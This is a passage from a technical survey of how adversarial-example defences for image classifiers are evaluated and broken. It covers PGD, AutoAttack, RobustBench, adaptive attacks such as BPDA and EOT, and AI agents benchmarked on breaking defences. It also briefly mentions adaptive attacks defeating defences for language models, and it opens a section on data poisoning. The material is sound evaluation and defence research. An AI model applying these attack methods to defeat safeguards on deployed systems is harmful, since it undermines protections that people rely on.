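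With the seven PGD steps used on CIFAR-10, each parameter update takes roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. Training against PGD also needs a larger network. When trained this way, the small networks predicted the same class for every image, though they could learn the task from unmodified images.

Training against FGSM would take much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets it produced a network that resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. This failure can be sudden. In one run recorded by Pan (2026) in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. After such a collapse, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, which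 would have led a developer relying on that test to think the defence was improving.

### How attack settings change the measured accuracy

The settings matter even for a sound defence. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%, and FGSM lowered that to 95.6%. PGD gave:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
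|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

All five robust accuracies come from the same network at the same perturbation budget. The error rate more than doubles, from 4.4% under FGSM to 10.7% under the strongest PGD run. The increase in percentage points was larger on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 87.3%. Accuracy there fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

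The same experiments also measure the error that comes from replaying old attacked images. Mądry and colleagues attacked a normally trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network with PGD and tested the defended network on the resulting images. It classified 86.0% correctly, compared with 45.8% under a direct attack.

Running PGD for more steps strengthens the attack only if the step size is suitable. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. The loss soon stopped rising, usually below the level that a better step-size schedule reached. An attack reported as "1,000-step PGD" may therefore be weaker than one reported with 100 steps.

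The choice of loss can matter even more. Attackers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For example, if a model gives three classes the scores 10, 8 and 4, and the first is correct, p is about 88% and the gradient is useful. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the model makes the same decisions, but p is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, and it can arise unintentionally.

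Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues with their improved version of PGD. The model kept 89.48% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. This was an extreme case, and the average effect of changing the loss was smaller. Over 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Choosing the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

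### Reading a curve of accuracy against ε

A single robust accuracy describes one budget. Many papers therefore plot accuracy over a range of ε, which also helps to expose a broken attack. Here are three invented CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ∞ attack:

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against ε = 8/255 | 87% | 80% | 71% | 53% | 18% | 0% |
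| Third model | 93% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 88% | 87% |

The value at ε = 0 is the clean accuracy. The true curve can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If a measured curve rises, something is wrong with the attack. The first two curves cross somewhere below ε = 2/255, and an owner who expects only changes smaller than the crossing point would do better without the defence.

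The third model, which looks best at every budget from 2/255 upwards, has an impossibly high accuracy at ε = 128/255. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The model has to give that square a single label, which is right for about one image in ten. The attack must have failed, and its results at smaller budgets can't be trusted either. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

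Their own curves show that a sound defence kept its accuracy at budgets no larger than the one used in training, but on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε = 0.3. A comparison at one fixed ε would miss a drop just above that value.

### AutoAttack

To avoid tuning an attack separately for every defence, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
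- The second is Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) loss. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each pushing the image towards a different wrong class.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine wrong classes. It succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

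Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, to explore widely. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Croce and Hein fixed settings such as the 22% and the three quarters once for all models and datasets, so the user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε.

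The DLR loss deals with the scaling problem. In its basic form, for an image that the model still classifies correctly, it is:

DLR = −(highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 10, 8 and 4 this gives −2/6. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/600, which is the same. The loss reaches zero when the best wrong class draws level with the correct one. (The version in AutoAttack aims at one wrong class at a time and has a slightly different denominator.)

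Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the ones before it, so the result is the per-input worst case over all four. The mix matters because each attack sometimes fails badly. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell behind the best of the four, and the largest gap on any model was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

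Disagreement among the four attacks can be informative. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack, the only black-box attack of the four, reduced it to 20.44%. The three white-box attacks had all the information that Square Attack had, so they should have done at least as well. They did worse, so the defence was probably interfering with the gradient they rely on.

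### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them presented at leading conferences. For 49 deterministic models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was a model that its developers had attacked with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with far less computation. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower figures than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

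The drops changed the ranking. The following table compares the model of Mądry and colleagues with defences by Carmon and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, Wang and Zhang, and Pang and colleagues. All are CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
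| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |

In the published figures, the top two defences beat the 2017 model by about 20 points, but under AutoAttack they do worse than it. According to Croce and Hein, the most robust models were all variations or refinements of plain adversarial training, although the published figures made the field appear to have moved well beyond it.

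The conjecture about gradient attacks held up fairly well. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by only three percentage points. On their MNIST model, the most successful single attack was Square Attack, which falls outside the conjecture because it uses no gradients. It lowered accuracy only about two points more than Auto-PGD did.

AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact figure is intractable in general. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Later researchers have tried to improve on their four hand-picked attacks. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that searches for good combinations.

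### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the attack independently of the people who submit models. They list each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and architecture, and whether its training used extra data. By the time of their paper, Croce and colleagues had evaluated more than 120 models and published over 80 of them for others to download and attack.

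A fixed attack is reliable only for defences it can handle, so RobustBench restricts what people may enter:

- **Usable gradients.** The model's gradient must not be zero for most inputs. A defence that rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Gradient attacks then fail, and the black-box attacks that still work are weaker.
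- **No randomness.** The model must give the same answer each time it sees the same image. Random answers make the gradient noisy, and they blur the meaning of robust accuracy, since a model may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can be useful, notably in randomised smoothing, which supports mathematical guarantees.
- **No optimisation loop at test time.** Some defences solve a small optimisation problem for every image before classifying it, for instance to clean the image up. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that process is very difficult or very expensive.

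Readers can infer little about a defence's quality from its absence from RobustBench, since the rules may have excluded it. Croce and colleagues say that the excluded kinds of defence, when they lack a proof of robustness, often hinder standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and that testing them fairly takes an attack designed for each one. They concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests appear.

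To discourage people from designing defences that work only against AutoAttack, the leaderboard's maintainers accept results from other attacks and publish the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's. The software also warns users when a result looks unreliable. For the top models in 2021, the lowest known accuracy barely differed from AutoAttack's. The leading model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the combination of attacks that the model's inventors used.

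### Fifty images in the tutorial

RobustBench's software comes with a tutorial in which Croce and colleagues attack the model of Carmon and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The model gets 46 of them right when nobody attacks:

| Attack | Correct out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 92% |
| Ordinary PGD | 29 | 58% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 27 | 54% |
| Both versions of Auto-PGD | 26 | 52% |

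The fall from 58% to 52% comes from the stronger attacks, because the model and the images stay the same. The full AutoAttack evaluation adds two more attacks, yet the model's accuracy is higher, at 59.53%. More attacks can't raise accuracy on the same images, so the difference must come from the images. The full evaluation uses all 10,000 test images, while the tutorial uses only 50, which happened to include a larger share of images that are easy to attack.

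Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. At 52% on 50 images, the 95% interval is about ±14 points, which easily includes 59.53%. Fifty images are enough for the tutorial, which only demonstrates how to run the software, but they are too few for a reliable measurement. A rival defence could appear six or seven points better merely because it was tested on 50 easier images.

### VanillaBench and the price in clean accuracy

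RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each defended model, but not what a similar undefended model would achieve, so a reader can't calculate the accuracy cost. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing baselines in July 2026 for 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard, covering three datasets. (CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger ones.)

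He compared each model with several kinds of undefended, or "vanilla", model. One set of baselines came from published rankings of ordinary classifiers, from which he took the best model, the median, and the median of the top ten, with and without models trained on extra data. Another was the best model available in the year the defended model appeared. The last was an undefended model of the same architecture, which comes closest to a controlled comparison. The table gives average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

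| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best vanilla model | Gap to matched architecture | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

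The gap to the best vanilla model includes the accuracy loss from both the defence and an older or smaller architecture. It is the relevant figure for a company that could deploy any model. The gap of 3.5 to 17.5 points to matched architectures is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

Even that estimate is rough. Only 90 of the matches are exact. For another 94 models Bunzel found no published vanilla accuracy and used a related architecture as a proxy, and two models have no match at all. A popular large network, WideResNet-70-16, gets the baseline of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, for example. If the larger network would do better without a defence, as seems likely, the proxy understates the cost. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the gap is smaller among exact matches, but there are only ten of those. The baselines also come from different papers with different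 training recipes, and some defended models used extra training data that their baselines lacked. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption has no defended CIFAR-10 model above 64% clean accuracy, although the average is 87.49%, so the figures here come from the tables.)

These averages can be used to estimate how often attacks must happen before a defence prevents more errors than it causes. If an attack at ε = 8/255 would leave an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 0% accuracy, the average defended model recovers 53.44 points, or about 56% of the lost accuracy, but is 7.59 points less accurate on clean inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is therefore worthwhile when more than about 12% of inputs are attacked, since 7.59 ÷ (7.59 + 53.44) ≈ 0.12.

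The top CIFAR-10 entry at ε = 8/255, from Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the best vanilla model's 99.5%. Robust accuracy on this test has risen from 44% for the 2017 model to 60% for Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model, 67% in 2021 and 75% in 2024.

Bunzel found no model in RobustBench more recent than 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues presented a close competitor at a conference in 2025. Their paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reports their own measurements of 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two models' robust accuracies differ by only 31 images in 10,000, too few to establish which is more robust without the results for each image. Their clean accuracies differ more, by about two percentage points.

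The experiments by Wu and colleagues also suggest that much of the recent progress comes from artificial training data. They adversarially trained the same network on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and artificial images from a generative model. Its accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% with nine artificial images for every real one. A new training method that uses such data may owe most of its lead on the leaderboard to the data.

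### Is ε = 8/255 too strong?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 alters images so heavily that a simple detector would catch nearly all of them. If so, a leaderboard based on such attacks may rank models by how well they resist something that would rarely succeed in practice.

They trained an ordinary network, without any robust training, and attacked it with AutoAttack and five other methods. Their detector splits an image into its spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, and a simple classifier then judges from the strength of each frequency whether somebody has tampered with the image. For each attack they calculated the share of images that both fooled the network and escaped the detector:

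success under detection = attack success rate × share of attacked images that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network every time, which supports the 0% assumed in the break-even estimate. One version of the detector caught all the altered images, so AutoAttack's success rate under detection was 0%. A version with a simpler classifier held it to 7%. Lowering ε didn't make AutoAttack effective against the detector, and the detector did even better on larger images.

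The main reply is that the detector is part of the defence, so tests must let the attacker target it too. Lorenz and colleagues aimed all their attacks at the network alone. An attacker who knew about the detector could add its output to the loss and look for a change that fools both. Their result therefore applies only to attackers who don't know the detector exists.

By their own figures, the detector would also give the network little protection. Two older attacks, DeepFool and the method of Carlini and Wagner, got past the detector without any knowledge of it and fooled the network on 53% and 43% of images, respectively. Both look for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD has no reason to use less than its full budget. The detector's published score on AutoAttack also implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of unmodified images, assuming the test contained equal numbers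 of modified and unmodified ones. Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by about the same number of percentage points on average.

Lorenz and colleagues are still right that RobustBench's percentages don't predict how often attacks on a deployed system would succeed. RobustBench ranks defences under one demanding, well-defined condition, whereas a real attacker may need to avoid notice, may be working with much larger images, and has no reason to choose a budget of exactly 8/255.

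## Retesting defences with attacks designed against them

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. An attacker targeting one defence can do better by reading its code, working out which part stops the standard attacks, and redesigning the attack to get around it. When researchers have retested published defences with these adaptive attacks, the claimed robustness has often shrunk or disappeared.

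### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy counts only the images that it gets right whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. An attack tries some of those changes. If it finds one that causes an error, the image is certainly vulnerable. If it finds none, there may still be one that it missed. Therefore:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy measured under any attack

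Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one way around the defence.

Gradient masking can make a model with no robustness appear as accurate under attack as it is on clean inputs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded in extremely fine steps. The rounding hardly ever changes which class has the highest score, so the network makes the same mistakes as before. But the gradient is now zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A researcher using PGD could report a robust accuracy of 95% for a network whose true figure is 0%. An attacker could still succeed by deleting the rounding step, or by estimating the slope from the scores of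 slightly different images.

Tramèr and colleagues found an unintended obstacle to attacks in a published defence by Verma and Swami. The defence's code in effect computed log(exp(y)), which in exact mathematics returns y unchanged. In computer arithmetic the operation was unstable, which made the gradients useless to an attacker.

### Approximating a broken step and averaging over a random one

Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does 101, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. Athalye and colleagues introduced a way around this, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA):

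1. Run the image through the complete defence, including the rounding.
2. Work backwards through the network to compute the gradient, but treat the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged.
3. Use that gradient for an ordinary PGD step, and repeat.

If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the approximation is:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

The approximation works because g(x) is close to x. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations, but over many of them it still moves in a useful direction. Step 1 has to keep the real rounding. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. If g changes its input a lot, the evaluator needs a different smooth approximation of g.

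Random defences need a different remedy. If a defence resizes each image at random before classifying it, the gradient differs every time, and a change computed for one resizing may not work for the next. The evaluator therefore looks for a change that works on average. At each step of the attack he draws n random resizings t₁ to tₙ and averages their gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × [∇ₓ L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ L(tₙ(x))]

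L is the loss for the correct label, and E is the average over all the resizings the defence might choose. The method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues found that only ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven turned out to rely on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Here are three of the seven, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

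| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had tested it against attackers who considered a small set of fixed resizings, and had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that broader attack using EOT and reduced the model's accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

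Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. In the inventors' own tests, images made to attack another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack, which had far more information, only lowered it to 80%, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. In the retest, the defended model was less accurate under attack than the plain adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one.

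PixelDefend is an early example of purification, in which a generative model redraws each image as a more typical one before it reaches the classifier. Its inventors thought an attack on the whole system impractical because the gradient would have to pass through a very long computation and would shrink to almost nothing. BPDA avoids passing the gradient through that computation. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

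Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two defences that didn't mask their gradients, both of which were forms of adversarial training. This is some reassurance about the method, since a retest that broke every defence, sound or not, would be much less informative.

### Checks that expose a failed attack

A researcher can often detect masking without knowing how to defeat it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected checks based on evaluations that had gone wrong. Most of them compare two attacks when theory already says which should do better:

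| What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| An iterative attack beats a single-step attack | The iterative attack is stuck, or its step size is wrong |
| A white-box attack beats a black-box attack | The defence is masking the gradient |
| A larger budget gives more successes, and an unlimited one brings accuracy to zero | The attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness |
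| Random changes find no errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is searching badly |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack succeeds once the evaluator fixes a random defence's random choices | The attack has a fault that has nothing to do with randomness |

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing white-box and black-box attacks image by image, because a black-box attack that does worse on average may still succeed on images where the white-box attack failed.

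An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails must contain a mistake. Researchers have sometimes misread this check. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image plain grey. They took the steep fall in accuracy as ε grew as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same curve that it did, because a classifier can only guess the class of a plain grey image, and 40% is far better than guessing.

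Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" for showing that a defence is sound. Some useless defences would probably pass every check, and the work of Mądry and colleagues, which has held up well, doesn't satisfy all of them. The checks can show that an attack went wrong, but somebody still has to design a better one.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

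According to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To check how good these evaluations were, the researchers chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got around all of them, although most had already undergone an adaptive evaluation.

One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are largest, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Xiao and colleagues designed the defence to do this. AutoAttack's results on it also looked suspicious, because the black-box component did better than the white-box ones. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over thousands of random points around the image to smooth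 out the abrupt changes in the loss. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

For Verma and Swami's defence, removing the unstable operation and choosing a better-behaved loss reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with several restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

When Tramèr and colleagues retested Mixup Inference, nearly all of its robustness came from the classifier it was added to. The defence blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. The classifier had already been through a form of adversarial training and had 42.5% robust accuracy without blending. The defence's inventors reported about 57% with blending under their own adaptive attack. When the retest included the blending in the gradient calculation, accuracy was 43.9%, a gain of 1.4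 points instead of the claimed 14.5 or so.

Some of the retests required very little ingenuity. Pang and colleagues had trained an ensemble of networks to make different mistakes, so that one change would be unlikely to fool them all. They claimed 48.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues started from the inventors' own attack and improved it one stage at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
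|---|---|
| Inventors' version, with 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original | 5% |
| Several repeats of the second attack | 0% |

Changing a single number cut the claimed accuracy by almost half. The defence's inventors had tried many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and failed for the same reason.

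Detectors did no better. One compared the network's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, and rejected the image if they differed in an unusual way. Its inventors claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. It catches standard PGD easily because PGD makes the network abnormally confident in its wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and still matched when noise was added. The classifier mislabelled all of these images, and the detector caught none of them.

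Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way people evaluated defences, since the necessary tools already existed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Inventors had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering whether it suited their own. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues offered the inventors their code or attacked images. Every team accepted that the attacks worked except one, which never replied.

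A defence can also keep some robustness after failing a retest. The robustness of one system built from adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37%, and the evaluators thought it unlikely to fall much further. But plain adversarial training does better than 37%, so the more complex system had no measurable benefit.

### Dummy classes and the wrong test of success

An attack can have good gradients and still optimise the wrong objective. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a recent case involving dummy-class defences, in which a network for K classes has 2K outputs. Each real class, such as "cat", has a partner, "dummy cat". During training, the network learns to classify ordinary cat images as "cat" and attacked ones as "dummy cat". In use, the program reports either answer as "cat".

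The attacks in AutoAttack try to push some other output above the correct one. If z_y is the score of the correct class, the condition for success is:

z_y − (highest score among all other outputs) < 0

Suppose that an attacked photograph gets a score of 4 for "cat", 7 for "dummy cat" and 5 for "dog". The condition holds, because 4 − 7 is negative. But the program translates "dummy cat" into "cat", so the model is still right. The attack has spent its budget pushing the image into the one place where an error does no harm. The correct condition treats the two partners as one class:

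max(z_y, z_y+K) − (highest score among the remaining outputs) < 0

Here z_y+K is the score of the dummy partner. For the photograph this gives 7 − 5 = 2, so the attacker must continue until "dog" or another class scores higher than both.

Yu and colleagues built an attack that lowers the scores of the real class and its corresponding dummy class together, and adjusts how much it targets each as the scores change. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a leading dummy-class defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 29.52% under this attack. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, although the networks may differ too much for a close comparison.

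As Yu and colleagues describe it, the defence has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, so it seems to satisfy RobustBench's entry rules. Those rules concern whether an attack can search effectively and don't cover a model whose outputs mean something different from what the attack assumes.

The problem extends beyond image classifiers to large language models. According to Aigazine, researchers from several AI companies and universities reported in October 2025 that attackers who adapted their approach could defeat nearly all of 12 defences for these models.

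### How much depends on the evaluator

The result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of the person who designs it, whereas AutoAttack gives nearly the same number whoever runs it. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and a student spends an afternoon on another, we can't rank the defences by the results. A defence may even look strong because nobody capable has tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones.

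Researchers don't always agree on what "adaptive attack" means. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code was enough to break Sabre, a defence presented at a major security conference that year. Sabre's developers replied that they had taken the term to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered attacks designed specifically for Sabre to be outside the scope of their paper. They also said that attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model. That exclusion is hard to defend, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient if something else works better.

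I think the objection is right about rankings but is a much weaker reason to distrust the retests. A successful attack is easy to verify, since anyone can run the altered images through the model, check that they are within the budget and count the errors. The evaluator's skill affects how many vulnerable images are found, but it can't create errors the model doesn't make. So accepting a retest that lowers a defence's accuracy from 57% to 5% doesn't require trusting the evaluator's judgement. That trust is needed when an adaptive attack leaves accuracy at 57%, because a more skilled evaluator might have found more errors.

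A high figure is more believable when evaluators show how hard they tried to lower it. For the system that kept 37%, Tramèr and colleagues reported that doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times gained only about one more percentage point. They also noted that the design was simple and gave no obvious cause for masking. Such evidence is much stronger than a table of standard attacks, though it doesn't prove the figure is right.

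Evaluators can also combine fixed and adaptive attacks, using a fixed attack to screen many models under equal conditions and then adaptive attacks to test the ones that look best. They should quote the lower result for each model, as RobustBench does when somebody supplies a lower one.

### Agents that break defences

Automation might make the results depend less on the attacker's skill. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, but if a program could design them competently, researchers could test every defence with the same automated attacker and the same amount of computing time.

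*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could break defences. An agent here is a large language model that can read files, write and run code, and revise its work after seeing the results. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code, and 24 from a self-study course that rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within a stated limit on the changes. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

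| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

The percentages are as published, but one figure caption in the same paper gives the older model's total as 9 real defences instead of 6. The newer model did better on real research code but worse on the tidy exercises, so results on the exercises were a poor guide to results on real code. With so few defences, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could explain part of the difference.

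Much of the difficulty had little to do with designing attacks. The agents worked in four stages, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the number of real defences that survived each stage of the work was:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Get the defended model to classify an image | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to an iterative attack | 11 |

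The agent failed on 29 of the 51 defences before it began an attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The attacks themselves were also weak against defences that masked their gradients. The agents could take steps in the direction the gradient indicated, but they never correctly identified how to repair the gradients, which is the task people need adaptive attacks for.

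Scores rose quickly. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These models are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that, for attacks on language models, agents designed methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the agents relied heavily on ideas from earlier attacks.

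A perfect agent wouldn't score 100% on the real defences, because some of them may work. For example, the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is just above half its clean accuracy (43.57%), so AutoAttack would fail to "break" it by the benchmark's definition. If an agent fails to break such a model, the benchmark can't show whether the agent missed an attack or there was little left to find.

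## Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, and tests of data sanitisation

Because poisoning works through the training data, every change to the poison, the poison fraction, the filter or the random seed requires training another model.

Testing poisoning attacks and defences can take a lot of computation even with small models. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested linear models on four datasets, with ten random splits of each, six poison fractions plus zero, three versions of the attack, and six defences plus no defence. This meant training more than 5,000 models, not counting the runs needed to design the poison. On a loan dataset, designing each batch of poison took another 120 short training runs. The amount of computation is one reason so much of the evidence comes from linear models and small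 datasets.

The attacks here are indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker wants the model to do badly on ordinary inputs. (Backdoors hardly change overall accuracy and need other measures.)

### Random label flips and optimised poison

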